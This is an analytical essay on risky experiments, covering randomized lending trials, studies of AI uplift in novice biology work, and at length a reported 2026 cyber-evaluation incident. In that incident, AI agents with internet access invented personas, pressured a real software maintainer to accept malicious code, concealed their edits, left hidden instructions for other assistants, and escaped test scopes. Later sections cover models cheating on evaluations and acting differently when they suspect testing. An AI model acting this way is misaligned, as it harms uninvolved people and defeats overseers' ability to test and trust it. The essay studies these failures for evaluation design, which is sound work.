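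### Who takes the risk in a random trial

The bank loses money on a trial of random approvals, but the people who default may lose more. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes such a trial at a South African lender that charged an annual rate of 200 per cent on four-month loans. The typical loan was $127, or 40 per cent of the borrower's monthly income. Borrowers who defaulted could face calls from debt collectors, a court summons and deductions from their wages. The lender didn't tell applicants that chance had played a part in its decision.

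The trial covered 787 rejected applicants, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. Loan officers first set aside anyone they considered hopeless. A computer then randomly assigned the rest to approval or rejection, but the officers approved only 53 per cent of those assigned to approval. Their discretion protected some people from loans they couldn't repay, but it also meant that the trial produced no evidence about the applicants they had set aside and no repayment records for those they still refused.

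Six to twelve months later, the applicants in the group chosen for approval had higher incomes, were more likely to have kept their jobs and were less likely to have gone hungry, although they also reported more depression and stress. The loans also seem to have made a profit, but less than the lender's ordinary ones. So the lender had probably been too strict, and it could not have learned this from its existing borrowers.

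A later trial in Nigeria included applicants with lower credit scores. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) studied 46,937 people who applied for loans through a phone app. The lender approved half of them whatever their credit score, unless it suspected fraud. First loans were about $3 to $36, at annual rates of roughly 200 to 290 per cent, with no fee for late payment. After about three months, applicants who would otherwise have been refused had clearly better well-being, by 0.28 standard deviations, but no measurable change in income.

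Among the borrowers the researchers surveyed, 23 per cent had defaulted at least once, which barred them from borrowing from that lender again. This exclusion can be a serious loss. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* reports that many people default on digital loans because of a temporary setback beyond their control.

These trials weaken the objection that random lending exploits people. The applicants had asked for the loans, and on average they were better off with them. But an average gain doesn't compensate the people who default. A lender could better protect them by keeping the loans small and forgiving any that aren't repaid.

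If the lender announced this in advance, though, more borrowers might default, and the results would no longer apply to ordinary loans. It could avoid that problem by deciding beforehand to forgive the debts but telling borrowers only after they default. Those borrowers would keep their wages, but they would still have spent some weeks worrying about the debt.

Forgiveness wouldn't work for bail, because if a court released defendants at random and one of them attacked somebody, the victim would have had no say in the experiment and nothing to gain from it.

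## A laboratory trial that used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one

Some experiments would endanger so many outsiders that nobody can run them. The direct way to test whether AI helps people build a biological weapon would be to give volunteers an AI system and a laboratory and let them try, but a single success could start an epidemic.

Governments and AI companies therefore rely on indirect tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do serious harm, or help someone do it. In biology, these evaluations usually focus mainly on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio. If 10 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone and 20 per cent succeed with AI as well, the ratio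 is 2. If nobody succeeds without AI but somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has given people a new ability.

To measure uplift safely, researchers use harmless stand-in tasks that they think need the same abilities as the dangerous ones. Most earlier studies had people write plans or answer questions. The ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues could list for such studies ranged from 0.94 to 2.5. But someone who can write a plan may still be unable to carry it out.

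*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with AI finished it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

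The study is more useful for its advice on choosing a stand-in task. Above all, the task must stay safe even when a beginner gets it wrong. Hardly anyone should be able to do it without AI, and it should resemble what an attacker would do. It should also have separate parts, so that someone who fails one can still be tested on the next, and scoring should leave little to the observer's judgement. But the more closely a task resembles a real attack, the more dangerous it tends to be.

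### 153 novices and eight weeks

The largest hands-on trial so far took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit research group. As Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

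A statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the newest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help someone who had got past those filters.

The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to work out a method, learn to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

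Three of the five tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (cloning), and producing a virus. These were the "core" tasks, because building a virus from a genetic sequence requires all three. The virus was adeno-associated virus, which cannot reproduce by itself. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, it is also generally simpler to build than influenza. The researchers also kept the tasks separate, so nobody went through the whole process.

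| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. It represents four people with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

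The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days earlier. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in cloning. Those 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who gets far in a task has passed all its earlier steps.

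After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of any improvement. So AI probably helped a little, but the data are also compatible with its doing slight harm or more than doubling the success rate.

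### What the null result rules out

A null result means a trial found no statistically significant difference. Whether it is reassuring depends on how small a difference the trial could have detected.

Suppose AI really doubled the success rate on the core tasks, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of people each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this:

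$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent in a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, and the 0.84 gives the 80 per cent chance of detection. With $p_1=0.066$ and $p_2=0.132$, each group needs roughly 317 people, about four times as many as the trial had. The trial used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, but that would still need about 250 per group.

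The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder for beginners than the pilot tests had suggested.

This also shows a weakness in the Los Alamos advice to choose a task that hardly anyone can do without AI. If 30 per cent of people had succeeded without AI, about 40 people per group would have been enough to detect a doubling of that rate. A very hard task works well only if a large share of people can do it with AI.

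Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so doubling them would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would have raised the rate to about 17.5 per cent, was 73 per cent. The trial would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase in the success rate, to 33 per cent.

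The main result was an uplift ratio of 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial gives good evidence against a fivefold uplift in this setting, but almost none against a doubling. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance how large an uplift would be dangerous (for example, fivefold) and recruit enough people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. If the result is null, researchers should then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect above that limit. This is a better standard than "no significant difference", which a very small trial can easily produce even when there is a real effect.

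### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the success rates before the results came out. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
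| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with AI. If the true rate were 27 per cent, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. But they may have been right about the ratio, since going from 12 to 27 per cent is an uplift of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval.

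The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This seems about right, since the trial ruled out large effects but not moderate ones. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate rose to 0.7 per cent.

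### Large gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger uplift in computer-based work. The study covered 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one task each, either with AI or without.

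With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The study reports that they were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats that figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The effect is still large, and the interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, excludes a small one.

On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But on many sets, the AI models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one, the best model scored 60.5 per cent alone, while novices with AI scored 42.2 per cent. So the novices could have got more correct answers from the AI, but they didn't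 ask for them or didn't trust them.

This helps explain why the two studies differ. A novice at a computer can complete the task by copying a model's answer, but a novice in the laboratory has to recognise whether the answer is right and then carry it out by hand. That gap may narrow as machines do more of the physical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology tasks that involve using software, reports that a model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA.

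AI helped on every set but one. For that set, all the novices received the key scientific paper at the start, and those without AI scored 58.2 per cent, slightly more than the 53.4 per cent of those with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper spared the novices the part of the work in which AI is most useful. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer, but it suggests that uplift depends on what people can easily find without AI.

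### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave the models a picture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to find AI less helpful. The internet group, which had no AI and so couldn't test its opinion, became more convinced that AI would have helped.

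Better models may not help much if tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another obstacle in the participants' notebooks and conversations. In cloning, people first had to choose the right parts and a suitable method, a task suited to a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, only 29 people were using a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

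The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). If all 60 people had made the right choices and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished. That would have been 32 per cent of the AI group, well above the 18 per cent in the internet group.

This estimate has the same problem as a bank's repayment records, which cover only the people who were given loans. The researchers saw a fair test of hands-on skill only for people who had chosen correctly, and those people may have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed even if they had chosen correctly. They also report that the mid-2025 models made important mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and handled badly worded questions less well. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find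 more uplift.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse because the simplest routes to it need only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives this some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But very few people mastered all three core tasks, so inexperience still stopped nearly everyone within the eight weeks.

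The detailed records made this second analysis possible. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of uplift should concentrate on detailed descriptions of what went wrong and give up on statistical significance, since people differ too much and the groups will always be small. Concentrating on these descriptions is good advice, but giving up on statistical significance goes too far, because knowing what went wrong in 77 people's experiments doesn't show how many of those people would have failed without AI.

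### From a harmless virus to a real attack

Inferring the risk of an attack from test scores takes several steps. A model that answers questions well may help a novice answer them. That novice may then do better in a laboratory with a harmless virus, and someone who can do that work may also be able to make a dangerous virus. The studies by Zhang and Hong and their colleagues tested the early steps, but nobody has tested the last step. The trial also differs from a real attempt in ways that could make it overstate or understate the risk.

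The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while an attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention. Participants also worked with a simpler virus and never had to combine the tasks.

Other differences made the trial harder than a real attack would be. An attacker could take more than eight weeks, work through the night, or ask other people for help, all of which the trial ruled out. He might also care more about succeeding than a student who is paid by the hour, even with a bonus for finishing. An attacker who tried hard enough would probably learn to use AI better than the participants, who had a four-hour introduction.

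The trial measured the average effect on novices, but an attack needs only one capable person or group. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about four people would have completed all three core tasks. Nine did, so a few participants were better at everything, or more persistent. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five worrying uses of its Claude models in September 2026, and all five involved scientists. Their research could have supported the development of biological weapons, though that may not have been their aim. A trial with novices gives little evidence of how much AI would help people with scientific expertise.

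AI could give novices a small uplift on the harmless virus but a large one on a dangerous virus. Laboratories worldwide use adeno-associated virus, and a novice can find plenty of help with basic techniques online. If good public instructions are scarcer for a dangerous virus, AI might add more, or it might add less because the models would also have had less to learn from.

These worlds are indistinguishable in the sense used earlier, because every permitted trial with the harmless virus has the same expected results in both. Similarly, a driver can't learn from crossing a sound footbridge whether the town maintains its road bridge equally well. Most of the forecasters thought that success in the trial's tasks would be associated with the ability to build an influenza virus. Their informed opinion is the best evidence available about this untested step.

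### Can anyone check that a stand-in is similar enough?

Vaccaro and colleagues propose replacing such opinions with a calculation. Experts would describe each task with a list of numbers, 18 in the paper's example, for features such as complexity, the time required, and how much biology or chemistry is involved. One formula turns the lists for two tasks into a similarity score, and a second turns that score into a probability that uplift on the stand-in task predicts uplift on the dangerous task, which they call the target.

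If $S$ is the similarity, the second formula is

$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 S)}}$$

In the worked example, the stand-in task is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target task is planning how to obtain materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. The similarity between the two tasks is 0.78, which gives a probability of 0.88 when $\beta_0=0.75$ and $\beta_1=1.59$.

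They chose these two values only for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. With the same values, a stand-in with a similarity of zero would still have a 68 per cent chance of being valid. Their proposed standard is also low. It counts a pair of tasks as valid if the correlation between the two uplifts is at least 0.25, but a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6 per cent of the variation. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest a stricter standard of 25 per cent of the variation.

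In real use, researchers would estimate $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ from data. For each pair of tasks, they would measure uplift on both the stand-in and the target, then see how well the first predicts the second. But they need a stand-in because they can't safely measure uplift on the target.

Vaccaro and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that researchers first test the method on similar but distinct tasks. For example, researchers could measure uplift on twenty harmless tasks and check whether tasks with similar descriptions have similar uplift. If so, they could assume that the pattern extends to the dangerous task.

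This is a smoothness assumption, with descriptions of tasks in place of oven temperatures or slopes on Mars. Results from the twenty tasks can show that the assumption is false among harmless tasks, but not that it is true of the dangerous one. The dangerous task also differs systematically from the others, because the researchers chose the others for being harmless. In the worked example, the two tasks score nearly the same for knowledge and difficulty. They differ most in how easy they are to detect and in how reversible their effects are, how far those effects could spread, and how soon they would appear.

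These differences don't necessarily affect how useful AI is. For example, joining two pieces of DNA may take the same skill whatever the DNA is for. The similarity score would be most believable for narrow skills like this one, and least believable for a complete attack, where secrecy and fear of getting caught also affect what a person does.

A stronger test would order the harmless tasks by how closely they resemble the dangerous one and predict the result of each from the results of those before it. If the predictions got worse as the tasks became more like the dangerous one, researchers would know not to trust a prediction about the dangerous task itself. If they stayed accurate, that final prediction would be more plausible, though still untested. Scientists who already work legally with dangerous viruses in secure laboratories could also say which skills carry over. They couldn't show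 how a novice would do, and letting novices join them would bring back the original danger.

### Trials take longer than releases

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, drew five lessons from it in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Finding people who could run such a trial was harder than finding the money, and running this one took four such people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between his estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known sets of biology questions.

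Time is a more serious problem. The trial took eight weeks, but AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The schedule was still short in late 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group, which studies biological risks, first got access to OpenAI's new model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

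Righetti therefore proposes that companies keep using quick tests for every release and run a full trial about every six months to check what the quick tests' results mean. Future trials should, in his view, cover experts as well as novices, although expert teams are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because safeguards take months to develop.

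Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with later models by early December 2026. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. These predictions may be too low if bad advice caused many of the failures in 2025. *ABC-Bench* reports that leading models match or exceed experts at biology work on a computer, and SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable, but not distinctly more so than earlier models. Neither result shows how much these models would help a novice in a laboratory.

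Another test of GPT-6.2 Astra was even less like the real task. Sequitur Research asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Such a test is quick and cannot infect anyone, whereas tests of AI agents with internet access have sometimes affected the real world. But how useful its results are depends on both how closely the simulation matches a real laboratory and how closely the harmless organisms match dangerous ones.

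Righetti's plan to release first and run the full trial later works only if the company can undo its decision. A company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if the trial finds more uplift than expected, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The company can't do this once people have downloaded the model, so a trial that ends after the release comes too late.

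## A cyber test in which AI agents acted against real people

However well the beginners at Active Site did, they couldn't start an epidemic, because their virus couldn't reproduce. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a dangerous-capability evaluation that was much less isolated from the outside world. The AI agents had to break into a simulated computer network, but they had a real internet connection.

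AISI wanted to measure the full ability of the newest models to carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models on two simulated networks, one established and one new. In each run, an agent worked alone through many steps to find a target such as protected data. AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters, because a filter that blocks an action hides whether the model could have carried it out.

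The agents ran on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. This separation protected AISI but did little to protect anyone else on the internet.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

When AISI reviewed the runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
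| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages to real people and left hidden instructions for other people's AI assistants. One agent publicly offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

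The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But it says several cases came close to harm, because avoiding it depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

The 44 clean runs are weak evidence about the other five models. If AISI divided them evenly, each model had about nine runs. A model that goes out of scope in a quarter of its runs would still have a 7.5 per cent chance of nine clean ones. The rate of nine in 43 for Mythos 5 is also imprecise, because agents that reuse what earlier agents left behind aren't independent.

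### A judgement carried over from weaker models

AISI says that the agents acted this way to solve the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but this can't be the full explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act against outsiders online. Before this test, AISI hadn't been sure that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend, needed such instructions.

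AISI had found the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models. It admits it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Experience with weak models is a good guide to a stronger one only if behaviour changes gradually between them. The simulated Mars rover could rely on a limit to how much the ground changed from one square to the next, but AISI had no such limit for AI models. The earlier clean record was also ambiguous, because an agent that can't invent a convincing person won't do so in a test, even if it were willing to.

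AISI had two warnings four days before its agents first acted out of scope. On July 21, it published a finding that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. The same day, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked another company to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's models had to break out to get internet access, which AISI's agents already had. AISI's settings were common practice among evaluators, and four days was little time to redesign the test, but it would have been enough to pause it.

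AISI therefore found out by running its setup that the setup was unsafe. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. On July 28, three days after the first of these actions, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### Sealed tests and open ones

If AISI had run the test without an outside connection, no outsider would have been at risk, but AISI wouldn't have seen this behaviour. An agent that would attack a stranger and one that wouldn't can leave identical records when neither can reach a stranger. With a connection, testers can tell the two apart, but only because one of them attacks someone.

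AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that an ordinary capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test has to find out whether the model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. AISI designed the July test to measure ability, but open internet access also gave the agents an opportunity to misbehave. The maintainer bore part of the risk without agreeing to it, much as a victim would if a court released defendants at random.

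A convincing replica could avoid this trade-off. If an agent can't tell a sealed copy of the internet from the real one, it should act the same way in the copy, without hurting anyone. Indistinguishable worlds were a problem for the driver who couldn't tell whether she lived in town A or town B, but they are useful to a tester who knows which world the agent is in.

In earlier AISI simulations, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed case of any of four models sabotaging research. But those models were older than Mythos 5 and the study concerned a different kind of misconduct, so it gave little reason to expect good behaviour in July.

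### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Mythos 5 back in the same situation after the incident, without an internet connection. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its full history with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.

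The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and places, so the researchers first rewrote it in neutral, accurate terms. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The agent continued from there for up to 50 turns while another AI model made up realistic results for everything it tried.

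They ran this 25 times each with 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 16 additions, for 225 runs per model. They counted a run as a continued attack if the agent harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real didn't lower its attack rate. Even with 16 such additions to its summaries, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers gave it the same summaries and asked directly about the attack, with about four additions it answered more often than not that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person.

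An explicit order worked much better. When the researchers added a section telling the agent not to attack, on top of the 16 additions, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find those three runs concerning, since a ban that fails 12 per cent of the time can't be relied on to prevent attacks. But the fall from 25 to 3 also suggests that AISI should have given clear instructions in July. It is uncertain how much a ban would have helped then, because the agents wouldn't also have had the 16 additions.

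The same inconsistency appeared in other models. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

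### Evidence that fits both worlds

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by saying that the maintainer was simulated. One of its most common arguments was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. But many human programmers keep such files too. If the file is as likely with a real maintainer as with a simulated one, finding it shouldn't change the odds, just as the driver's diary can't change her odds on the bridge.

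Another argument was circular. Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible test would never require an attack on a real person, so the person it was attacking couldn't be real. This assumes that the attack was part of the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model tends to reach conclusions that let it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning whenever it led to a completed task, but they lacked the information about training needed to check.

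Depending on the model, the agents reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked.

### Could a replica have shown this earlier?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

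| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping, when it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
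| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons come from the models' written reasoning, so they are only indicative, but they suggest that the two zeros have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might attack. AISI missed this ambiguity when it relied on its experience with earlier models.

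The results also show that AISI could have used a replica to learn before July that Mythos 5 was willing to attack outsiders, without putting any at risk. The model attacked in most of these runs, and its reasoning described the online services as real more often than as simulated.

But the researchers built these challenges after the incident, when they knew what to look for. Before it, AISI hadn't expected agents to use their internet access against real people, so it would have had little reason to build a simulated maintainer for them to deceive. A replica contains only what its designers, or the model that runs it, can imagine, whereas the real internet already contained a maintainer, sceptical bystanders and traces of other agents.

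The 60 per cent rate in the simulated challenges is also not a reliable guide to what would happen in an open test, because those challenges all started after a series of failures, which may make an agent more likely to attack. In the real test, Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions of any kind in 21 per cent of its runs, and most of those actions were part of one sustained effort.

### When the agent recognises the test

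A replica is useful only if the agent behaves in it as it would elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for two kinds of suspicion that could make the agent behave differently.

An agent that suspects nothing it does is real might attack in the replica but not on the real internet, so the test would overstate the danger. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for each of the others. The researchers considered this rate too high to draw conclusions about GPT-6 Astra from the replays of the incident, so they left the model out of the main comparison. Its attacks in the simulated challenges still broke the rules of its task, but they may not show what it would do to real people.

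An agent may instead behave well because it suspects that somebody is testing its conduct, in which case the test would understate the danger. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of runs. Newer Claude models attacked much less, but they also raised that possibility much more often.

Suppose an agent recognises a share $a$ of its tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in a share $p$ of the others. The attack rate that the tester sees is

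$$(1-a)\,p$$

If $p$ is 60 per cent and the agent recognises 99 per cent of its tests, the tester sees attacks in 0.6 per cent of runs. An agent that never recognises a test and has a $p$ of 0.6 per cent produces the same result. In similar situations outside the test, the first agent would attack 100 times as often as the second if it didn't suspect a test.

Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which would normally put its true attack rate in these challenges below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That is good evidence about how it behaves in the replica, but even more runs of the same test wouldn't show what it would do if it believed that nobody was testing it.

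A tester who counts only the runs in which the agent's written reasoning shows no suspicion may still include runs in which it suspected a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose of the challenges, it identified them as a test of alignment in 45 per cent of its answers, although it had raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but the absence of suspicion in an agent's written reasoning is still poor evidence that it suspects nothing.

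When an agent has recognised that it is being tested in a replica, its misconduct deserves much more weight as evidence than its good behaviour. In July, Mythos 5 called its targets simulated and attacked them, but they were real. OpenAI has reported that its models also suspect a simulation in 0.76 per cent of internal traffic from actual use. An agent that attacks because it thinks nothing is real could therefore make the same mistake outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the agent says that it is in one.

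### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's replays, confirms that Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions in nine of its 43 runs and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also notes that AISI had disabled the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally available models. Their absence matters for the risk to the public, but it matters less for whether the model can be trusted, since a filter that stops an attack doesn't change what the model was trying to do.

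Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better alignment. That seems right, because the replays fit both explanations. Telling the two apart would require a replica that the newer models don't recognise, or good records of what those models do in actual use.

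On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. AISI, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, had given its agents access deliberately. A model has a better excuse for believing it is in a simulation if its instructions say so than if it made up the idea itself.

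European Union regulators have been in talks with both Anthropic and OpenAI, WDEZ reports.

### What safer tests may hide

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October 1, it had made enough changes to resume most of its testing, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Each change makes harm less likely but also removes some information.

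Internet access is no longer the default, and staff have to justify it for each test. Where access is necessary, finer controls limit what an agent can reach. An agent with fewer tools may seem less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. Testers also can't learn whether an agent would leave outsiders alone if it has no way to reach them.

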